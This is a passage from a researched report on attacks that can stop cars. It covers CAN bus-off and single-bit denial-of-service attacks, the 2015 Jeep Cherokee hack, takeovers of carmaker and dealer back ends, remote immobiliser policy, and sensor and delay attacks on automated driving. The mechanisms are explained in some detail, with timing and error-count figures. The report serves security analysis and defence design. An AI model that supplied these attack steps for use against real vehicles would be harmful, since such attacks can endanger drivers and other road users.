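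Blocking unexpected discharge would also cause problems for honest owners. Some want to power a house or a campsite from their car, but few cars officially support this through the fast-charging port. The Driven, an Australian news site, reports that most makers of two-way chargers rely on workarounds that draw power from a car while it appears to be charging. A car that stopped every unexpected discharge would block these chargers as well as the attacker's equipment, unless the manufacturer also added an approved way for owners to take power out.

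## Silencing control units while the car is moving

The error rule that locked the key out of a parked car also applies when the ignition is on and the units for the engine, brakes and steering are exchanging messages. An attacker who controls one unit, or connects a device to the wiring, can use that rule to disconnect another unit while the car is moving. The danger depends on which function stops and what the driver can still do manually.

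### How control units take turns and count errors

CAN has no central controller to allocate turns. A unit with a message to send waits until the bus is free and then starts. If two units start together, the identifiers at the front of their messages determine which one continues. Each sender compares the bit it sends with the bit on the wires, where a 0 overrides a 1. Suppose one identifier begins 0010 and the other 0011. The first three bits match. At the fourth, the second unit sends a 1, reads a 0 and stops sending, while the first continues. This process, called arbitration, always gives priority to the lower identifier, so manufacturers give low identifiers to urgent messages.

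After arbitration only one unit should be sending, so it treats any difference between the bit it sends and the bit it reads as an error. The protocol has four other error checks, including a checksum. A unit that detects an error normally sends six 0s in a row, a pattern that never occurs in a valid message. All the other units then discard the message, and its sender automatically resends it.

Every unit keeps a count of its own transmission errors. A failed transmission adds 8 and a successful one subtracts 1. Above 127 the unit becomes error-passive, which means that it can still send messages but its error signals consist of 1s and can no longer interrupt anyone else. Above 255 it enters bus-off and disconnects. Starting from zero, 32 failures in a row are enough:

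32 × 8 = 256

One failure raises the count as much as eight successes lower it, so the count climbs only if more than one transmission in nine fails. Ordinary electrical noise causes far fewer failures than that. The doctoral thesis *From Attack to Defense* (Cho, 2018) gives the usual error rate as at most one wrong bit in 100,000. At that rate, a 120-bit message fails about once in 800 attempts. A healthy unit on sound wiring should therefore almost never disconnect.

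### The bus-off attack

*Error Handling of In-vehicle Networks Makes Them Vulnerable* (Cho and Shin, 2016) showed that an attacker can make a healthy unit disconnect itself. According to *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, the idea already existed in theory, but Cho and Shin were the first to carry it out.

The attacker sends a message at the same moment as the victim and with the same identifier, so neither sender withdraws. The victim counts an error at the first bit after the identifier where it sends a 1 but reads the attacker's 0. Both units automatically resend and collide again, so the attacker needs to prepare only one message to cause 16 collisions, which bring both error counters to 128. After that, the victim's error signals can no longer interrupt the attacker's messages, so the attacker's count falls. The victim's count rises by 8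 in each collision and falls by 1 when it resends successfully. This is a net rise of 7 per message, so the victim disconnects about 18 messages later.

The attacker does not need to know what the message means. Authentication codes don't prevent the attack, because the collision destroys the message before any unit can check the code.

Cho and Shin first tested the attack on three small hobby computers linked by a 500 kbit/s bus. The victim sent a message every 10 milliseconds, and in all 1,000 trials it disconnected after just under 0.2 seconds. The attack is difficult because its timing has to be right to within a single bit. Of 50,000 attempts, 58 caused an error when the attacker relied only on the regular interval between the victim's messages, while all 50,000 caused one when the attacker used the order of messages on the bus.

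The researchers then connected their equipment to a stationary 2013 Honda Accord and a stationary 2016 Hyundai Sonata. They attacked one of each car's own units and forced it into the error-passive state in 13 of 15 attempts on the Honda and 14 of 15 on the Hyundai. They could not read those units' error counters, so they inferred the values from their own device, whose count rises in step with the target's. To test full disconnection, they attacked a small computer that they had added to each car's network, and it dropped out after about a second. The Michigan group's later lockout of a parked car confirmed that production units do enter bus-off. Neither experiment shows how a car behaves when it loses a production unit at speed.

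Flooding the bus is a cruder way to silence control units. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, a 2025 survey, cites an experiment in which the attacker sent 6,000 top-priority messages a second, so no other unit could transmit. Flooding silences the whole bus and is easy to notice, whereas the bus-off attack silences one chosen unit with little extra traffic and causes errors that resemble those from a loose connector. A flooded bus recovers when the attacker stops, but a unit in bus-off may stay disconnected.

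CAN in Automation, the protocol's industry association, argues that arbitration by priority is a useful feature, not a weakness, and that carmakers should secure every external interface instead. Priorities do keep urgent messages from waiting behind trivial ones. But if securing the interfaces is the only protection, one overlooked interface exposes the whole bus.

### An attack that sends no messages

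A year later, Palanca, Evenchick and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Stealth, Selective, Link-layer Denial-of-Service Attack Against Automotive Networks* how to cause the same disconnection without sending a message. Their device waits for the victim's message and overrides a single 1 with a 0. The victim reads the wrong bit, counts an error and resends the message, and the device does this 32 times. At 500 kbit/s, a failed attempt with a full-length message takes about 0.3 milliseconds, so the victim can be off the bus in roughly 10 milliseconds if no higher-priority messages intervene.

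*A Vulnerability in Modern Automotive Standards and How We Exploited It* (Maggi, 2017) puts the cost of the device at $30. The CAN standard itself requires the attacked control unit to disconnect, so the attack works on every manufacturer's cars and a software patch cannot remove the weakness. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, issued an alert, *CAN Bus Standard Vulnerability*, and notified some carmakers. It also notified some healthcare companies, because hospital equipment uses CAN too.

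Maggi called the attack undetectable because the detectors of the time examined whole messages and would find only a message cut short by an error. But newer detectors described by Serag and colleagues monitor individual bits and can recognise such interference. The 2017 device had to be connected to the car, but later research showed that software on many ordinary control units can also manipulate single bits, so an intruder could carry out the attack remotely.

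### The Jeep on the motorway

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used forged messages to stop a Jeep Cherokee on a St. Louis motorway from miles away, without forcing any unit into bus-off. The driver, the *WIRED* writer Andy Greenberg, had agreed to take part but did not know what would happen. Greenberg told PBS News Hour that the pair began with the radio and windscreen wipers and then cut the transmission, although the programme's presenter said they had killed the engine. Either way, the car lost drive where the road had no hard shoulder, and lorries passed as it slowed to a halt. The researchers could also disable the car's brakes and could steer it in reverse at low speed.

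Miller and Valasek had broken into the Jeep through its head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen, which was connected to the mobile network. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, writes that they could have reached any of 1.4 million vehicles in the United States from a living room, as long as the vehicle was switched on. A gateway chip was supposed to keep the head unit from sending messages to the car's internal network, but the chip accepted new software without checking its source. The pair attacked the Jeep hundreds of times during their research, and the car never reported a problem to the manufacturer.

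The manufacturer had known about part of the weakness for 18 months. In a chronology for the regulator, FCA US (2015) states that an outside tester found in January 2014 that a communications port was open by mistake. New cars received a fix from July 2014, but owners of existing cars could not get one until 16 July 2015, and then had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. A week later, the mobile operator ended the long-range risk by blocking the port across its network, which required no action from owners.

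FCA US denied that the vulnerability was legally a safety defect, but recalled the cars, about 1.4 million by the regulator's count, at the request of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's follow-up investigation, reproduced on a consumer website as *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, examined 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, including three of stalled engines, and confirmed none. Miller says that the attack left almost no forensic evidence, so the lack of confirmation proves little. But 26 of the 30 reports came in after *WIRED* had published its article, which suggests that publicity prompted most of them.

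The repair blocked remote access but did not change what forged messages could do on the bus. In 2016 Miller and Valasek plugged a laptop into a Jeep that did not have the update. According to Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016), they could then apply the parking brake and jerk the steering wheel round while the car was moving.

### What the driver can still do

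A unit in bus-off still has power and keeps running its program, but it no longer exchanges messages. Other units detect that its data have stopped and switch to preset values. Cho describes the usual result as a "limp home" mode, in which warning lamps light up and the car runs for a limited time with reduced functions, such as a cap on engine speed.

Losing propulsion is the most likely way for a moving car to come to a stop where it should not. The accelerator pedal in a modern car is an electronic sensor, and Maggi gives the 2010 Toyota Prius as an example of a car in which the throttle commands travel over CAN. A car without drive still coasts. If air and rolling resistance slow it by an average of 0.4 m/s², then from 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) it rolls

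27.8² / (2 × 0.4) ≈ 970 metres

That is usually far enough to leave the road safely. Maggi sees no direct hazard in losing the throttle and expects attackers' motive to be extortion. This assessment understates the danger to a car in heavy traffic with no hard shoulder, as in St. Louis.

In most cars a steel shaft still connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, so the driver can steer without power assistance, but with more effort. Losing assistance is worst in the middle of a bend. The brake pedal likewise still pushes fluid to the brakes without assistance, but the driver may not be able to press it hard enough for full braking. If the driver achieves 8 m/s² with assistance and 3 m/s² without, the braking distance from 100 km/h grows from 48 to 129 metres. Losing automatic emergency braking matters only when the car needs it, but a driver who relies on it may then brake too late.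 Headlamps have no mechanical substitute, so many manufacturers design them to switch on when the messages controlling them stop.

Some newer designs remove the mechanical links. In a steer-by-wire car, sensors read the position of the steering wheel and motors turn the road wheels. Infiniti's Q50 kept a shaft that a clutch could reconnect in an emergency, while Tesla's Cybertruck has no shaft. Many brake-by-wire systems keep a hydraulic path from the pedal as a back-up, but fully electric brakes do not. Without a mechanical or hydraulic connection, the back-up has to be electronic too, and a spare steering motor is of little use if it receives its commands over the same bus the attacker has flooded.

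With no one in the driver's seat, the physical links from the steering wheel and brake pedal can't serve as a backup, so a driverless car needs redundant steering, braking and power that its own computers can use.

### Keeping intruders away and catching them

Carmakers can limit the damage by putting the entertainment system and the brakes on separate buses, joined only by a gateway that forwards permitted messages. According to CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio*, Audi told the regulator during the investigation that followed the Jeep recall that its online services ran on a separate hardware module and that a gateway divided the vehicle's networks. Separation works well against the two disconnection attacks because they depend on electrical collisions, which do not cross a gateway that receives and resends whole messages.

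The gateway then becomes the obvious target. Miller believes that if the Jeep's chip had verified new software, the pair would probably have given up and shown only that they could take over the head unit. Tesla added such a check after researchers at Keen Security Lab reprogrammed its gateway in a similar attack. But a gateway cannot protect units from an attacker on the same bus. Maggi points out that in most vehicles the diagnostic port connects directly to the internal buses and is within reach of anyone who borrows, parks or repairs the car.

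Flooding is easy to detect by counting messages. For the bus-off attack, Cho proposes that a unit reset itself if it has 16 transmission errors in a row and then detects another unit successfully sending a message under the first unit's identifier. A wiring fault can cause the errors but not the other unit's message. On the test bus, this defence kept the victim working. It would miss the 2017 attack because the device in that attack never sends a message.

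False alarms limit how a car can respond to a detection. Cho also developed a detector that recognises each unit by the drift of its clock, with a false-alarm rate of 0.055%. At 100 checks a second, a detector with that rate would raise a false alarm about every 18 seconds. That might be tolerable if the car only logged detections for later analysis, but not if it disconnected units while travelling at speed.

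A monitor on the bus can use the error rule against an attacker by destroying a flooding unit's messages until the unit's error counter disconnects it. Serag and colleagues point out that this fails if the attacker has bypassed the unit's CAN controller and so no longer follows the rule. Disconnecting the hijacked unit could also be dangerous if it runs the brakes. Relays that cut off a section of the bus work against more attackers but may also disconnect healthy units in that section. *CAN Disabler* (2026) proposes hardware that would block unauthorised transmissions in each unit before they reach the bus.

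Serag and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on defences, only five of which deal mainly with availability. They found no effective defence against any of the four availability attacks easiest to repeat on other cars, including flooding and the bus-off attack. They used a strict standard, counting a defence as effective only if it prevents nearly all variants of an attack at moderate cost. Some of the defences they rejected would work but require new hardware in every control unit.

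### Letting a disconnected unit return

Under the CAN standard, a unit in bus-off may rejoin after it has observed 128 sequences of eleven 1s, which takes 1,408 bits, or 2.8 milliseconds, on an idle bus at 500 kbit/s. Rejoining immediately would work well against Cho and Shin's version of the attack, because the victim's messages still get through after each collision and the unit would be absent for only a few milliseconds in every 200. It would achieve almost nothing against the 2017 version. The attacker could disconnect the unit again within about 10 milliseconds, before it had completed a single message, so the function would come back only when the attack stopped.

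Even without an attacker, automatic return has risks beyond the disruption a faulty unit causes by reconnecting. Steering assistance that cuts in and out may be harder to handle than none, because a driver pulling hard on the wheel could swerve when it returns. Cho notes that engineers often recommend manual recovery or a controlled shutdown, because bus-off usually indicates a serious fault. This advice is less suitable for a car travelling at high speed than for a parked one.

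Manufacturers can also turn off automatic resending, which most CAN controllers allow. Each collision then destroys one message and adds 8 points to the victim's error count, so a unit that sends every 10 milliseconds would last 0.32 seconds against the 2017 attack instead of about 0.01. However, messages lost to ordinary noise are not resent either, so receivers must wait for the next scheduled one. Serag and colleagues add that some recent attacks do not depend on resending.

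### Newer networks

CAN FD, a faster version of CAN, carries up to 64 bytes per message instead of 8. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) reports that CAN and CAN FD are still the most widely used protocols in modern vehicles. CAN FD uses the same arbitration and error counters as CAN, and Serag and colleagues conclude that all the CAN attacks they compared probably work on it too.

They also examined two possible successors. CAN XL allows a unit to turn off its error handling, which should make it impossible to force that unit into bus-off. But a hijacked unit could do the same, and then nobody could force it into bus-off to stop it from flooding the bus. 10BASE-T1S, a form of Ethernet in which several units share one pair of wires, has no error states to exploit. However, its units take turns according to numbers that software can change, so a hijacked unit could probably still deny others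 access. These conclusions come from reading the standards, without attacks on real hardware, although a later formal analysis of CAN XL confirmed several of them.

Both successors have room for proper authentication codes. Serag and colleagues checked the associated security protocols mathematically and found that they protect against an outsider without the key, but not against a hijacked unit that already holds it. Authentication also does not stop that unit from occupying the wires. Giving each unit its own cable to a switch would prevent its transmissions from colliding with other units' messages, but would add cable to a wiring harness that is already the third-heaviest component of a car, after the engine and the chassis.

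## Remote services that can stop many cars at once

An attacker who taps a car's wiring can usually disable only that car. The servers of a carmaker, lender or alarm company send commands to thousands or even millions of cars, so one stolen password may be enough to stop many of them. Someone could stop cars by abusing a command that the service already offers. An outage could also stop cars that need the service's permission to start, and a software update could break something cars need in order to drive.

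### From the owner's phone to the control unit

A tap on "unlock" in a phone app sets off a chain of requests between separate computers. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, reconstructed the first part of the chain for an unnamed carmaker's Australian customers. The owner uses a password and a second check to log in to an identity server, which holds the customer accounts. The server then issues a token, a piece of data that the app attaches to later requests as proof of the login. The app sends the unlock request and the token to a telematics server. That server passes the command to the car's telematics unit, which relays it to the control unit that works the locks.

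Every computer in the chain relies on the checks made before it. The telematics unit can verify that a command came from the maker's server, but it cannot check whether the person who logged in was the owner. Once someone has a token, Shah writes, "it's pretty much game over". Encrypting the link to the car does not help at that point, because it protects an intruder's commands just as it protects the owner's.

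Carmakers' employees, dealers and tracking companies can also reach owners' cars this way. According to Curry, an attacker could have used the Subaru employee website that he and Shah broke into in 2024 to find a car from its owner's surname and postcode, or from its number plate. InfoconDB's *Unexpected Connections* summarises a conference talk about a carmaker's dealer platform on which an outsider could create a national administrator account, transfer ownership of cars and then use the cars' remote controls. Some carmakers and fleet operators buy tracking from outside companies. Curry's team found flaws at one of these, Spireon, which serves more than 15 million vehicles. ITPro's *Research* reports that the flaws gave access to all of Spireon's devices, which are common in emergency vehicles, and could be used to unlock vehicles and start their engines.

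*Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, October 2026) reports new research that traces more than a third of connected-car software vulnerabilities to external apps, websites and cloud services. These services probably matter more for mass attacks than that share suggests, because a flaw in an identity server can expose every customer, while a flaw in a dashboard computer may expose only the cars an attacker can get close to.

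### The Texas Auto Center case

In February 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop. They had bought the cars from Texas Auto Center, a dealership that sold to people who could not otherwise get credit. In exchange, they let the dealership fit a device under the dashboard that could sound the horn or disable the ignition if they missed payments, according to the ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack*. Staff controlled the devices through a website.

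The dealership at first blamed the complaints on mechanical failure. On 17 March, police arrested a 20-year-old former employee and charged him with felony breach of computer security, as Carlton (2010) reported in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*. The details of the intrusion are police allegations. The dealership had closed his account when it laid him off, but he allegedly logged in with a colleague's password. Schneier (2010), in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, quotes *Wired*'s report that the intruder began by looking up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 people whose cars had the device and went through it alphabetically, altering records, disabling cars and setting off horns.

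The attack ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). By then the intruder had reached about 9% of the equipped cars. Owners had paid for tow trucks, and some had missed work and lost wages.

The devices were built to disable cars on command, so the intruder didn't need a software flaw. An ordinary employee's login gave access to every car on the list, and nothing stopped the person using it from disabling one car after another. A mechanic could not have found a broken part, because the device was working as designed when it kept the car from starting. If only a few cars had been affected, the dealership could have gone on suspecting a mechanical fault for a long time.

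### Two carmakers' login servers in 2026

In *Hacking Two Automakers* (7 November 2026), Shah and Curry described how they had gained control of the servers that handled customer logins for two carmakers, which asked not to be named. The servers ran identity software from ForgeRock, now part of Ping Identity. Its administration console still had the default password, although ForgeRock's security guide tells customers to remove or protect the console before putting the system into service. A filter was supposed to block outside access to the console, but the researchers found a way around it.

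From the console they could run their own programs on the login servers. They changed the email address and password of a test account, signed in through the normal app and received the same tokens as the real customer. Shah and Curry say they could have opened a session for any customer account on the affected servers. An account with a connected car gave access to the car's location and operating data, its door locks, and remote engine start and stop.

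They tested the full attack in the United States in February 2026, using only their own cars and those of consenting owners. While the owner of one test car stood beside it, they unlocked the doors, started and stopped the engine, and locked the car again, according to The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026). They did not immobilise a car. The car was parked and they had started its engine remotely before stopping it, and neither researcher reports stopping a car that someone was driving or preventing an owner from starting one.

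An attacker with the same access could try to strand owners by repeatedly starting their engines until they run out of fuel. An idling petrol engine burns roughly 1 litre an hour, so emptying a 50-litre tank would take about two days, or longer if the car switches itself off after each remote start. The access could have caused widespread disruption, but the evidence does not show that it could have stopped the two carmakers' fleets.

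Owners would have had little warning, because changing an account's login details did not sign the owner out of the app, and the researchers could send its notifications to their own phone. Both carmakers fixed the fault about two hours after the report. Mascellino (2026), in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, notes that the researchers report no malicious use but do not say whether they looked for it.

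Shah and Curry found a different way into the Australian systems in July 2026. The carmaker's website sent visitors code containing an administrator's login details, which were intended for a test system but also worked on the real one. Starting from a number plate, the researchers could identify the owner's account, take it over and unlock the car. Shah had also found an internal tool that let staff add features to a car or a second user to an account, but it offered no direct remote control. Shah gives no date for a fix.

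Whether an intruder can immobilise cars thus depends partly on which commands the carmaker built. PortSwigger's *Grand hack auto* reports that, after an earlier round of research on several brands, Curry said most installations could only track, unlock and start a car. Curry worried that competition would push carmakers to add more powerful remote controls before they could secure them. If a service includes a command to block the starter, an intruder with the access Shah and Curry had could use it to immobilise a car without having to drain anything.

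Some devices that people add to their cars already have a command to immobilise the car. *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, a university study, examined six add-on systems that owners control by phone over Bluetooth. Three had critical flaws that would let a malicious phone app unlock, start or immobilise the car. The study estimates that more than two million vehicles are exposed. The attack does not go through a back end, and Bluetooth has a short range, but an attacker who got many owners to install a malicious app could reach all their cars through their phones. Each owner has to update the device by hand, so many devices will probably stay vulnerable.

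### The BYD Shark 6 demonstration

In September 2026, the Australian television programme *Four Corners* showed a security expert interfering with a Shark 6, a plug-in hybrid pick-up truck from the Chinese carmaker BYD. The expert could listen through the cabin microphones, work the door locks and control the audio, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). The programme also showed the wipers coming on and the headlights going off while someone drove the truck at night. The expert never stopped the truck or prevented it from starting.

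The programme had asked the security company Fortify Labs to simulate a manufacturer's remote access and show how someone could abuse it. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) explains that the work did not examine how an outsider would get in. The testers needed physical access to install software on the head unit, after which they could control it remotely. For the lights and wipers, they connected a small computer to the truck's CAN bus, where it imitated a hijacked control unit.

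BYD objected that nobody could do this remotely. It also said the head unit's software could use the microphones and location only if someone in the truck approved a request on the screen. Zurvas (2026), in *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims*, agrees with BYD and calls the programme biased for looking only at Chinese-made electric vehicles. Fortify Labs says the risks apply to carmakers everywhere, and credits BYD with separating the head unit's software well enough to keep the testers from reaching the cameras.

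BYD is right about the lights and wipers. The demonstration shows what forged messages can do once they are on the car's data bus, but not whether BYD's servers, or an intruder who controlled them, could put those messages there. The headlights are still worrying, because designing them to switch on when their control messages stop does not protect against a forged message that switches them off.

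BYD was preparing an update to block this route into the head unit, but gave no date, and was assessing whether messages on the internal network needed extra checks. Neither measure would stop BYD itself from disabling cars. A manufacturer that can send new software to a control unit can also send software that disables the unit, and the car will accept it because it comes from the manufacturer. Better passwords therefore give little protection to a government or bus company that distrusts its supplier.

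Such a customer could cut the connection. Before the tests, Fortify Labs removed the SIM card from the telematics unit so that the truck could not reach BYD's servers, and the truck could still be driven for the filming. But an owner who does this loses remote updates, including security fixes, and possibly automatic emergency calls. A fleet operator could instead route all traffic through its own server and pass on updates only after testing them. That protects against a sudden command from the maker, but finding a harmful function hidden in an update would take considerable expertise.

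### When a car needs permission to start

Most cars can start without any server. The car checks the key over a short-range radio link, so it can start even where there is no mobile signal. When Nissan shut down the Leaf's app, and when it later withdrew the service from older cars, owners lost remote heating but could still drive.

Some anti-theft systems and add-on devices instead let a car start only while it has a current permission. A lender's device may allow the car to start until the next payment date, then require a new code or message. A breath-alcohol interlock, which courts in some countries order for people convicted of drink-driving, tests the driver's breath before the engine will start, and may prevent the car from starting if the driver misses a service appointment. An attacker who shuts down the company behind such a device can immobilise cars without sending them any commands,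 because they will not start once their permissions run out.

A simple model gives the scale. Suppose 100,000 cars each need a new permission every 30 days, with the dates spread evenly. If the server is down for d days, the share of cars that can no longer start is

d / 30

A three-day outage stops 10% of the cars, or 10,000. If each device allows g extra days when it cannot reach the server, the share stopped by an outage of d days falls to (d − g) / 30, or to zero if d is less than g. With seven extra days, a three-day outage stops no cars and a two-week outage stops about 23%.

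The company's own response to a break-in can also cause the outage. The usual advice is to disconnect affected servers until investigators know what the intruder accessed, which protects customers' data but leaves the cars without permissions. Ransomware, which encrypts a company's files until it pays, has the same effect, and the company is under more pressure to pay when thousands of stranded drivers are calling.

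Designers of anti-theft systems face a harder choice about how to handle a lost signal. If the system blocks the engine, a jammer, a satellite fault or the operator's bankruptcy can immobilise an honest owner's car, but if it lets the car start, a thief can use a jammer to defeat it. One compromise is to ignore the lost signal as long as the driver has the right key, and to block the engine only after other signs of theft, such as a forced door or a tow. There is less reason for a device that enforces payment to block the car at once, since a lender loses very little by waiting another week for a payment.

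### Updates that break a working car

Remote updates let a carmaker repair millions of cars without the USB sticks and dealer visits used in the 2015 Jeep recall. But they can also put the same fault into every car overnight. A control unit may fail to start if the power drops while it is storing new software. Or the new software may work in the driveway but cut the motor after half an hour on the motorway, when two control units exchange a combination of messages that nobody tested.

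Manufacturers usually protect updates with a digital signature, which lets the control unit check that the software came from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The check does not detect the manufacturer's own mistakes. It also accepts software that an attacker has signed with the manufacturer's key or altered before the manufacturer signed it.

Carmakers can limit both risks by sending an update to a small group first. Suppose an update disables one car in 1,000 in a fleet of 500,000. Sent to everyone, it stops about 500 cars. If the maker starts with n cars, the chance that none of them fails is

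(1 − 0.001)^n

A trial of 1,000 cars has a 37% chance of missing the fault. A trial of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance, but would disable about five cars. The trial group also has to be varied, because a fault that appears only in hard frost will not show up in a thousand cars in Arizona.

The trial also has to last long enough for faults to appear. If the maker waits a day and the fault usually takes a week of driving to appear, the rest of the fleet will have the update before the first complaint arrives. An attacker can exploit this by writing an update that does nothing until a set date. Every car in the trial would work normally, and the whole fleet would later stop at once. Staging therefore protects well against mistakes but poorly against a patient intruder, who has to be stopped before the software is signed.

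Rollback means returning to the previous software version when the new one fails. The control unit keeps both versions in memory and switches back if the new one does not start properly or does not report that it is healthy. This works well for a unit that fails immediately, but is less help to a driver whose car loses power in the middle lane, and switching versions in a moving car would also be dangerous. Old software also contains old security holes, so a carmaker has to prevent attackers from using rollback to restore them, for example by allowing a return only to the previous version, and only for a few days.

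Speed and caution conflict most when attackers are already using the hole that the update closes, because waiting a week leaves the rest of the fleet exposed. Some fixes avoid this conflict because they change nothing in the cars. The two carmakers in the ForgeRock case could close the hole in about two hours by repairing their servers, and in 2015 the mobile operator protected the Jeeps by blocking a port on its network.

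### Limits on what a command can do

Above all, an immobilisation command should never stop a moving car. A device that interrupts only the starter circuit meets this condition because a running engine no longer needs the starter. In Texas, according to the police, the intruder deactivated starters, and the owners Carlton describes were stranded at work or at home. Devices that cut the fuel or the drive motor are more dangerous. With these, the car itself must enforce the rule, because the back end has only the speed that the car last reported, which may be a minute old.

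Immobilising a car remotely can be dangerous even when its speed is zero, because it may be waiting at traffic lights or on a level crossing. It would be safer for the car to accept the command only after the driver has switched it off and got out, and then to block the next start. This could still strand the driver somewhere remote or in bad weather, but not in moving traffic.

Limiting the number of commands reduces the scale of an attack. If a service allows r immobilisations a day and its staff need t days to notice an attack, the intruder can stop at most

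r × t

cars. Suppose a dealership the size of Texas Auto Center normally disables five cars a day and sets the limit at ten. If it takes three days to realise what is happening, the intruder stops 30 cars instead of more than 100.

Limits work best for rare commands. If a carmaker has two million connected cars and 200,000 owners start theirs remotely in the same hour on a cold morning, a limit on remote starts would have to be above 200,000 an hour to let genuine requests through, which would hardly hinder an attacker. A command that blocks a stolen car might be needed only a few dozen times a day, so its limit could be set close to that.

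The count must cover the whole fleet, because in the ForgeRock case an attacker could have sent one command from each of thousands of hijacked accounts without any single account showing unusual activity. A separate computer with separate logins should keep the count, because an intruder who controls the main server could otherwise raise the limit. An attacker could also use up the day's allowance with false requests, so that a car an accomplice is stealing can't be stopped. Staff therefore need a way to approve extra commands. Commands that release a car should not count towards the limit.

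Requiring a second employee to approve each immobilisation would have blocked the method that the Texas police described, since the intruder had only one colleague's password. It would do less against someone who had taken over the login server and could pose as both employees. Stopping that attacker would require both employees to sign the command with keys stored on separate physical devices, and the car to check both signatures. Double approval also takes time and money. It is reasonable for a lender, who can wait a few days, but awkward for a theft hotline at night and impossible for the everyday commands owners send from their phones.

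Carmakers can also leave out a remote command, such as the one that blocks the starter. An attacker who takes over the service then cannot block the starters of a million cars without first changing the cars' software. Lenders, the police and many owners would object to losing the command.

### The case for keeping remote immobilisers

Lenders argue that the device makes credit possible. The Register notes that Texas Auto Center's customers would not otherwise have qualified for a loan, and that the system was an alternative to sending repossession agents. An agent takes the car away, sometimes after a confrontation, and adds the cost to the debt. A customer with a blocked starter can pay and be driving again within minutes. Sounding the horn when a payment is late is milder than either measure.

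These advantages are real, but the customers carry most of the risk. People who accept such a device in exchange for credit are less likely to have a second car or savings for a tow truck. The owners in Texas lost wages. An intruder who worked through the list alphabetically would also have stopped people who had never missed a payment. When the lender blocks the wrong car, the owner has the same problem as the victim of an attack and has to persuade the company that controls the car to release it.

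The police can use a remote block to end a theft without a chase, which would endanger the people in both cars and anyone in their way. They can safely stop the thief from restarting the engine after a fuel stop. Owners want their cars back, and insurers want to pay fewer claims. Opponents reply that anyone who steals a police officer's or an operator's login can also use the command, and that a government could use it against people who have committed no crime. Better security can address the problem of stolen logins, but only laws and independent oversight can deal with misuse by the authorities.

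Much of this dispute is about stopping individual cars, but the danger of a mass attack comes from being able to stop thousands. A strict daily limit on the number of cars stopped would hardly affect lenders, who collect debts one customer at a time, or the police, who look for individual stolen cars. Blocking a car only once it is parked would not hinder lenders at all, but the police could no longer use the block to stop a thief on the road.

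An emergency start is harder to agree on. A lender's device could let the driver override the block for 24 hours, long enough to reach a hospital or get home, and the lender would lose only a day. In an anti-theft system, the same override would let a thief drive away, so it would have to require something the owner knows, such as a PIN that the car can check without contacting a server. An owner who forgot the PIN would still have to call for a tow.

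## Denying an automated driving system its inputs and computing time

An attacker at the roadside can make an automated driving system fail without breaking into the car. The system relies on light and radio signals from outside, and it has to finish its calculations before the scene changes. The attacker can therefore blind its sensors or give its computers more work than they can finish in time.

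### The processing chain and its time budget

Most automated driving systems work in six stages:

- Sensing collects data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses.
- Localisation works out the car's position from satellite signals, motion sensors and a detailed map.
- Perception finds other road users, signs and obstacles, and follows them from one image to the next.
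- Prediction estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds.
- Planning chooses a path and a speed.
- Control turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

Each stage needs the results of earlier ones, so a delay in perception also delays braking. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) puts the time available for camera perception at 33 to 100 milliseconds per image in the systems it covers.

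At 20 m/s (72 km/h), each extra 100 milliseconds of delay means that the car travels another 2 metres on old information. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead and the car can brake at 8 m/s². The braking distance is

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

That leaves 15 metres, or 0.75 seconds, for the whole chain from camera to brakes.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Outcome |
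|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 m | stops 13 m short |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | stops 5 m short |
| 1 s | 20 m | hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h |
| 2 s | 40 m | hits the pedestrian at 72 km/h |
| no detection | 40 m | hits the pedestrian at 72 km/h |

A correct detection that arrives two seconds late is worth no more than none at all.

Delays can also build up. If an image arrives every 100 milliseconds and takes 300 to process, a system that works through them in order falls further behind with each one. It finishes processing the tenth image 2.1 seconds after the camera took it. A system that always skips to the newest image keeps the delay below 0.4 seconds, but it discards two images out of three.

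The prediction stage can make up for some of the delay if the age of the data is known. A simple method is to assume that other vehicles have kept a constant speed. If the car ahead is braking at 5 m/s², the error in its predicted position after t seconds is ½ × 5 × t², which is 2.5 metres after one second and 22.5 metres after three.

In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a car whose object detector listed objects one by one until it produced an end symbol. The attack altered the camera image to delay the end symbol, which raised the average processing time from about 0.1 seconds to 3 seconds. They conclude that such a delay endangers both the automated car and other road users. But they had switched off emergency collision avoidance in the surrounding vehicles, which makes crashes more likely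 than in real traffic.

### Jamming lidar

A lidar takes the strongest pulse it receives as the reflection of its own laser. An attacker can mask the real reflections by firing many stronger pulses at the lidar. It then reports scattered false points, or no points at all, where there is a car.

Until recently, researchers had spoofed lidars only at short range, and only when the lidars were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that automatically tracks a moving lidar and can aim at it from 110 metres away. With the lidar on a car driving at 60 km/h, the attack hid objects with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at that speed.

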